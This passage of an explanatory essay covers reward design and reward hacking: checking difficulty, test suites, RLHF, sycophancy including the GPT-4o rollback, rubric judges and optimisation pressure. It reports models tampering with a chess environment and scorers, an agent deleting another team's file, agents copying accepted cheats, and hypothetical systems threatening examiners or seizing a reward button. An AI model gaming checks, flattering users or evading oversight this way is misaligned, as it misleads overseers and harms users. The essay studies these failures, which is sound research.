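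People often divide tasks into those that are easy to verify and those that are hard, but checking can be hard for unrelated reasons.

| What makes checking hard | Example |
|---|---|
| Cost | Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it |
| Delay | Finding out whether a new diet benefits people takes years |
| Disagreement | Managers may not agree on what makes a good document about company culture |
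| Hidden steps | A correct final answer does not reveal whether the reasoning was sound |
| Biased judgement | Reviewers may keep missing the same kind of error in a research paper |
| Danger | Releasing a powerful AI system would test whether it is safe, but a failure could be catastrophic |

Developers can overcome the cost of checking by spending more, and they can often reduce it by preparing. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a program, which take work to create once and then make every later check quick. Delay is harder to deal with, because a developer who cannot wait years for the results of a diet has to reward a proxy that appears sooner, such as weight lost in a month.

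More checking does not help if the people doing it disagree or share a blind spot. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) use the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria and that people misjudge in systematic ways. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by another member of the institute's staff, adds the category of tasks that are unsafe to verify. For example, a medical researcher can learn most about a drug by giving it to patients, but if it fails, the patients have already been harmed. Tests in a dish are safe but less informative.

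### Winning a game

In chess and Go, the rules define winning, so a reward for winning can express the goal exactly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned both games by playing against itself, received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It could only choose legal moves, and a separate program applied the rules, so it could earn more reward only by playing better.

A reward for winning matches the designer's goal only if the designer wants nothing but wins. A Go program trained with this reward gets the same amount for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so the reward does not favor larger margins. A designer who wanted an instructive opponent for beginners would need a different reward.

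How closely winning matches the intended goal also depends on what else the player can do. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview attempted this in 36% of 123 runs. The models had the same goal as AlphaZero, but they could also access the game's files. Because they could not win fairly, the results are weak evidence of how often they would cheat in a game they could win.

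### Proofs and final answers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It can also list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes any extra assumption. Unless the checker has a bug, a wrong proof cannot pass, however long or strange it is.

The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that every division has a value. The statement "there is a real number x for which 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but choosing x = 0 proves it in Lean. A statement can also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows.

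People can guard against this by reading the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually far shorter than the proof. This works well for a famous conjecture, whose meaning many mathematicians know, but less well in training, where a system may need millions of problems. If software translates these problems into formal language and nobody reads the translations, the system will earn some of its reward by proving mistranslated problems, which are often easier than the originals.

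Much training in mathematics uses no formal proofs and checks only the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that this encourages models to guess, or to invent reasoning that did not produce the answer. Checking only the answer would reward a student for simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, although the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. Testing many varied problems would expose this trick, because it rarely works, but would not expose reasoning that a model wrote after reaching a correct answer in some other way.

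None of this matters if the designer needs only one good result. Google's AlphaEvolve proposes solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Any arrangement that fits is a real solution, however the system found it, and the system does not have to do well on other problems afterwards.

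### Programs that pass their tests

A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the correct output. A set of tests is therefore only a sample of what the program should do, and a reward based on those tests covers only that sample.

Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises leap years, which are the years divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The developer writes three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 is, and 1900 is not. One program returns true for any year divisible by 4 but not by 100. Another returns true only for 2024. Both pass all three tests and earn full reward, but from 2001 to 2400 the first is wrong about one year, 2400, and the second is wrong about 96.

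Hidden tests help against memorising. If the developer also tests 20 years drawn at random from this period, the memorising program passes with probability 0.76²⁰, or about 0.4%. The incomplete rule passes with probability 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%. The developer would need about 1,200 random years to have a 95% chance of catching the incomplete rule, whereas one test of the year 2000 would catch both programs. But to write that test, the developer has to think of the exception, and in a large program nobody knows all the exceptions.

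Wei considers websites easy to check because any layperson can quickly tell whether one like Instagram is working. This is true of the parts a visitor sees, but a visitor could not tell whether the site stores passwords safely or could handle ten times as many users. Timbs, in *Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, similarly distinguishes checking software, which compilers and tests do extremely well, from verifying that it is the right system for the changing world it will be used in. Tests can still be a good reward for small, well-specified functions, but they are a weaker one for whole products, where much of the goal is unwritten.

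### When the checker is wrong

Checkers also make mistakes on the cases they cover. A developer who trained a model on the faulty questions and graders from the physics tests described earlier would sometimes penalize correct answers. The developer may not notice the problem from the results after training, since some language models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random.

The harm from wrong acceptances depends on how hard the task is. If a share p of attempts is right, and the checker accepts every right attempt and a share a of wrong ones, then the share of rewards that go to right attempts is

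p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones. If half of all attempts are correct, about 95% of the rewarded attempts are correct. If only 1% are correct, that share falls to about 17%, so the system learns mostly from wrong attempts. A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore be unreliable on hard ones, where developers most want their systems to improve.

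As with labels, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. When errors are random, a right attempt still earns the full reward, while a wrong one earns 0.05 on average. But if one kind of wrong attempt always passes, a system that does the task correctly 1% of the time can earn a hundred times as much by switching to it. Training will usually favour this shortcut once the system has tried it a few times.

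### How often models cheat

It is easier to measure how readily trained models look for such shortcuts than how often checkers fail. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks through a series of actions. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

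| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent followed the instruction literally and ignored something the user obviously cared about, without fooling any checker.

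More capable models did not try to break the rules more often in the tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules, and every model tried to break those rules at least some of the time. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks usually did more harm, but those networks all trained on the same flawed rewards, whereas AISI compared models that different companies had trained in different ways.

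A model's measured rate of cheating also depends partly on what the model is told and shown during testing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to look at, the rate was 70% for agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had not.

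All these figures probably miss some cases. AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and treats its counts as lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. In its own review of past tests, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but it warns that its search tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the search by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but a model might be better or worse at finding unplanted ones.

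### Rewards from real-world measurements

Profit, energy use and heart rate can also serve as rewards, with accounts or instruments supplying the numbers instead of human judges. Unlike winning a chess game, which is the goal itself, having a low resting heart rate is only a sign of what a patient wants. Resting heart rate usually falls as people get fitter, but it also falls if they take beta blockers. A system rewarded for lowering it gets the same reward for a given drop whether exercise or the drug caused it.

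Measurements can provide a score for work that is hard to judge directly. The AISI note on unsafe tasks suggests that a document about company culture, which has no agreed standard, could be judged by its effect on profit. But profit also depends on many other things. Suppose the document raises profit by 1%, and profits vary between similar companies with a standard deviation of 10%. Detecting the effect at two standard errors would take about 800 companies with the document and 800 without it. The reward would measure the right thing, but it would give very little information about any one document.

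More direct measurements also tend to be riskier. The same note describes training a system to make money by rewarding it for the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account, or a company that it may build by any legal means. The pretend account puts no money at risk, but it covers only a small part of running a business. The company's valuation covers much more, but a mistake shows up in it only after the system has made that mistake with real customers and money.

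### Can users steer measured rewards?

In the chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose building general-purpose AI on such measurements. They argue that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data, and that the world has many "grounded signals" that could serve as rewards, including costs, exam results, sales and health readings. They accept that a system maximising just one of these could not do whatever its user wanted, so they propose that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the goal is "improve my fitness", or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. The network would then adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user said they were.

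Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning this kind of system, thinks the plan would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he writes that a very capable system could raise the numbers by forcing the user to exercise endlessly, or by attaching the step counter to a machine that shakes it. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. It could also pressure the user into signalling satisfaction.

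Byrnes then considers the adjustable reward. In its simplest form, this would be a weighted sum

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are measurements and the user's feedback sets the weights. Adjusting the weights can only pick one reward out of this family. If every member of the family would lead a powerful system to do something terrible, a better way of choosing between them does not help.

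Silver had offered a partial answer in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. In one thought experiment, a system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver suggests that a system that responded to people's distress would change course long before that, though he adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. He and Byrnes disagree largely about whether correction would come in time. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the reward is sure to help only while the system changes the world slowly, which partly supports both positions. That condition holds for a fitness app whose advice the user can ignore, but not for a system that can prevent its user from changing the reward, which is the case that worries Byrnes. He agrees that training a system, watching it and fixing the reward works well today.

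A commenter on the essay argues that developers will have to solve much of this problem anyway. In the commenter's view, AlphaZero became so strong because its reward could not be gamed, whereas a system trained on gameable rewards would learn to write papers that look good and code that does not work, and so would never become very capable. Byrnes replies that a simple reward button would avoid this. The user tells the system to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only once the money is in the bank and has passed every check. Nobody has to supervise the steps, so the commenter's worry that human grading would cancel the benefits of automation does not apply. The system would need to learn from very rare rewards, which Byrnes expects future algorithms to be able to do. The arrangement would last until the system could seize the button.

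The commenter's remaining hope is that checking work is easier than doing it in many fields, including AI safety research. Byrnes doubts this for safety research. A bad business plan eventually shows up in the bank balance, but a system rewarded for convincing safety research would learn to convince people. The field's long-running disagreements suggest to him that wrong arguments often convince people.

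## Tasks that only people can judge

Nobody knows how to write a rule that decides whether a condolence letter is tactful or an explanation is clear, but most readers can tell. For such tasks, developers ask people to judge outputs and turn the judgements into a reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. In less than an hour, a person compared about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each.

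Judging also has an advantage over demonstrating, because a judge can prefer a backflip that they could never perform.

Training may involve millions of attempts, far more than people can judge. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge other attempts. Developers of language models call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

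### From comparisons to a reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the method into four phases, which repeat:

1. The current policy produces outputs, such as clips of a robot's movements or several answers to the same prompt.
2. Raters compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one.
3. The reward model learns to give higher numbers to the outputs that raters choose.
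4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn more of this learned reward.

The third phase usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater chooses output A over output B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward. Suppose raters choose letter A over letter B 80% of the time, and B over letter C 80% of the time. A probability of 80% corresponds to a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. If C has a reward of 0, then B has 1.39 and A has 2.77. The formula predicts that raters would choose A over C 94% of the time, although nobody has compared those two letters. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all three rewards would not change them.

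The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Developers train it by supervised learning, using the raters' choices as labels and log loss as the loss function.

The formula places every output on a single scale, which hides disagreement between raters. If raters choose a short answer over a long one 60% of the time, the short answer's reward is 0.41 higher. This gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent or 60% of them always want short answers and the rest always want long ones. In both cases, the policy with the highest reward gives everyone the short answer.

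### What raters can see and what they like

Raters can only judge what they can see. In their DeepMind post on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so the person watching thought it had succeeded. Raters can make the same kind of mistake with written answers. A rater who doesn't look up the sources can't tell a real citation from an invented one, and may prefer the answer with the invented citation because it seems better supported.

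Raters may also like things that the designer does not want. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a bias in raters' choices becomes a bias in the reward. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and pairs of answers in which one agrees with the belief and the other corrects it.

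For each pair, the raters' choices imply a difference in reward, as 80% implied 1.39 above. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average of these differences favours them. The answers that win more comparisons can still have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but loses to a tenth, very clear correction 99% of the time. The nine wins contribute 0.41 each, or 3.65 in total, and the loss contributes −4.60. The corrections therefore have the higher average reward, even though raters usually prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the ten.

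Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken view. They added such a view to factual questions, had a language model write 64 answers per question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the mistake became more common on these questions and less common on the others.

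Raters might favour answers that agree with a user's mistake because agreeing seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. If they often share it, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit preference data for a different bias, caused by changes in the raters' own state.

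### How much flattery do people want?

Several experiments have measured how users respond to sycophantic assistants. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

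Newer results suggest that the appeal of validation has a limit. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings were higher for neutral or mildly affirming answers than for critical ones, but fell once the answers became sycophantic. They fell somewhat less for some conflicts in personal relationships.

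Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model different instructions to create four assistants, and tested how well each kept to the truth when a user repeatedly pushed back. The assistant told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the assistants or used its feedback to revise emails. They rated the accurate assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between the assistants.

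The two sycophantic assistants did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model. A reward based on these ratings would therefore push an accurate assistant towards the ordinary model's behaviour, but would do little to make it more sycophantic than that. This limit offers little protection, because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. Also, these participants rated whole conversations, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons of single answers, and a small preference for agreement can affect each comparison.

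### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI introduced this kind of bias into ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

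OpenAI trains such updates on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes intended to make better use of users' stored information and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

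With the thumbs signal, the person who judges each answer also wrote the prompt, which Shapira and colleagues suspect is the worst arrangement. But OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new signal, so the thumbs data's contribution to the change is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had used as a reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users without helping them.

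Some of OpenAI's expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

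### Filling the gaps between judgements

A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has judged, and the comparisons it was trained on do not fully determine how it does so. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, whose tendencies can carry over. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The study scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same comparisons. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

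The same difference appeared in the language models before any training on preferences. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both language models, using identical data and settings. Training on more comparisons narrowed the difference, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. However, a reward model built from a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. The tests mostly used one-word answers, so they do not show how much the inherited preferences affect the scores of longer answers.

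Comparisons of longer outputs also leave the reward for each step undetermined. If a rater prefers one clip of a robot to another, the formula determines the difference between the clips' total rewards, but not how each total is divided among the steps. A total of 10 over two steps could be 10 and 0, or 5 and 5. Reinforcement learning commonly uses the reward for each step, so it relies on values that the raters never judged. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the policy on whole segments as well, and report better results on simulated robots.

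### Treating means as ends

People often choose something for what it will lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a good assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but a reward model fitted to her choices may reward vegetables instead.

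The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that people compare clips by adding up the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the rewards they expect after each clip ends. They prove that the fitted reward for each situation is its long-term value plus a constant if every comparison is between two single steps from the same situation and the comparisons link all the situations. A situation from which success is likely then earns a high reward even if success never follows. With longer clips, the fitted reward combines the true reward and this long-term value.

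Even a little of this mixing can be disastrous. In the paper's example, a system moves between three situations, which might be waiting, preparing and succeeding. Suppose waiting earns 0 and lasts 100 steps on average, preparing earns −1 per step, and succeeding earns 100 but sends the system back to waiting. The system can also keep preparing forever. The best policy completes the cycle, which takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

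Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 for preparing, a twentieth of the reward for success. Completing the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but preparing forever earns 5 per step. The policy with the highest learned reward therefore prepares forever and never succeeds. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make this likely:

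- The situations with high reward cannot be visited often.
- Some situations that promise high reward later can be visited often, but earn much less than average themselves.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ends. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, the learned reward was high when the player climbed the ladder, and the trained system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A system trained with a hand-written reward on the boat-racing game CoastRunners similarly kept collecting reward without finishing the race.

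Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this problem because the penalty for leaving a situation cancels the bonus for reaching it. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no such penalty built in.

Another example in the paper is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually makes the task harder. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might reward each short success. Curing the patient would end the therapy and the rewards, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the first exercise forever. A company would presumably notice and fix this fault, but the same reward model might also overvalue other intermediate steps. The theorem about small amounts of mixing covers only the three-situation example, and the paper leaves open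 how often the problem occurs in practice.

### When a small error allows a large loss

Developers often check a reward model by testing how well it predicts judgements held out of its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a low error on such a test guarantees a good policy. They measured error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards, as a share of the true reward's range. They measured the policy by its regret, which is how far its true return falls below the best policy's, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns.

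Their first result is reassuring. If every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. To keep regret below L, it is enough that

error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p × L

where p is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the data. The difficulty is that p can be extremely small. A language model can give so many different answers that most have almost no chance of appearing in any set of comparisons.

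Lukas Fluri's summary of the work gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers in ordinary English. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles rarely appear in the data.

Suppose a refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has 0. Harmful answers in the emoji style make up one in 100,000 of the answers in the data, and the reward model wrongly gives them 2 while scoring everything else perfectly. The average error is only 0.00002, but the policy with the highest learned reward always answers in the emoji style, so its regret is 100%. The formula guarantees a regret below 10% for this prompt only if the average error is below about 0.0000007.

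Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any error a developer accepts, some realistic datasets allow large regret, and sometimes every possible dataset does. For example, suppose the developer accepts an average error of 0.001 and there are 1,000 harmful styles that do not overlap. However the developer collects the data, at least one style makes up no more than a thousandth of it. The reward model can overrate that style by the full range of the reward and still stay within the accepted error. Similar results hold for RLHF, even with its usual penalty for moving away from the base policy.

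A reward model with low error can still be unreliable in training, even though a classifier with an equally low error would rarely be wrong. Training a policy on the reward model changes which outputs occur, so the policy may end up producing only outputs that the model scores too highly.

These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one or how likely the policy is to find the flaw. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and regards the results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes uses.

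### Correcting the reward model during training

The theorems apply to a reward model trained on a fixed set of data, but developers can keep collecting judgements. If the policy starts to use the emoji style, which was previously too rare to affect the reward model, the next round of comparisons will contain many examples of it, and raters will reject them. A hand-written reward is corrected only if its designer notices the problem and rewrites it.

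Developers can also choose comparisons that are likely to be informative. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This can reveal some errors before the policy exploits them, but not errors that all the models share.

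Fresh judgements correct only what raters notice and dislike. If raters prefer flattering answers, they will favour flattery again in another round of comparisons, and if they cannot see behind the robot hand, they will approve of it again. The method therefore works well on strange outputs that anyone would reject but poorly on errors that people find persuasive. It also needs people throughout training, which is one reason developers have looked for replacements.

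### Rubrics and model judges

One replacement is a language model that judges outputs with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for mentioning dehydration, and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that meets every criterion except mentioning dehydration earns 7 out of 10.

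A rubric makes part of the goal explicit, so a developer can read and correct it. But the judge may misapply the rubric, and the rubric may leave out parts of the goal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models.

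On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Its mistakes mattered more as training went on. Among the criteria it had newly begun to count as met since the previous check, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in medical training to 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

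A better judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it judged overall quality without them. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
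|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and the panel consists of language models that may have their own biases. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, kept rising under the strong judge, but most of the weight in those rubrics also rewards including content.

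In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to test whether a policy would exploit them. Depending on the bias, the judge added 0.5 to an answer's score for certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers tried each bias on two kinds of task, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. On medical questions, training with an unbiased judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

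In the other two cases, the rewarded feature was probably too rare in the model's answers for training to discover it. Among the six, exploitation tended to begin earlier when good answers already often had the feature. A flaw in the judge therefore does harm only if the policy comes across it. Fluri and colleagues' worst-case analysis doesn't account for this. But the most dangerous biases may be those that look harmless at first, because they favour something good answers usually contain.

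Developers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself repairs faults in the rubrics before training. Leaving out criteria at random reduces the reward for exploiting any one of them, but it cannot penalise a flaw in a response that no criterion mentions, whereas a repaired rubric can if someone has found the flaw.

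## How hard the reward is optimised

How much harm a flawed reward does depends partly on how hard a system optimises it. The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. A developer asks a language model for n answers to the same prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes up the proxy reward.

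### Choosing the best of n answers

Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50 and an average quality of 1.25. With 1,000 answers, these rise to 4.58 and 2.29. Choosing by quality itself would give an average quality of 1.77 with 16 answers and 3.24 with 1,000.

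The score exaggerates the improvement, but in this example a larger n always gives better answers. Selection also limits the damage from rare flaws, because choosing among n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. For example, harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, which one reward model overrated, made up one in 100,000 answers. Choosing the best of 16 would produce such an answer about once in 6,000 prompts, and the best of 1,000 about once in 100. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could produce one every time.

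### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones, whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

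For example, suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of −1. Each answer's score is its quality plus an error, which exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. A good answer scores above 3 with probability 1/4, because its error must exceed 2. A bad answer does so with probability 1/16, because its error must exceed 4. So 80% of the answers that score above 3 are good. The share falls to 60% among answers that score above 10, and to 51% above 100, which is hardly better than choosing at random. A very high score is almost always due to a very large error, and bad answers have errors that large nearly as often as good ones. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, 99.9% of answers scoring above 3 would be good, and the share would keep rising at higher scores.

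Kwa and colleagues prove that both patterns hold in general when errors are independent of quality. If the errors have heavier tails than quality does, then under mild conditions the average quality of the selected answers returns to the average of all answers as the cutoff rises. If the errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers rises without limit.

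In reinforcement learning, developers usually try to control such errors with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each output. The penalty does not prevent the problem when errors have heavy tails, because a model can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high score. In the 1/x² example, two small changes raise the average score without improving quality. Making errors above 1,000 happen once in 100 answers raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Making errors above 100,000 happen once in 10,000 answers also raises it by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.001.

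Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger reward model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found no extreme scores. If a language model produced the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

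These results suggest that errors are light-tailed, but the models were small, and Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. An upper limit on the reward, such as a test suite's maximum of 1 point, also rules out heavy tails. A reward based on profit has no such limit.

### When the true reward falls

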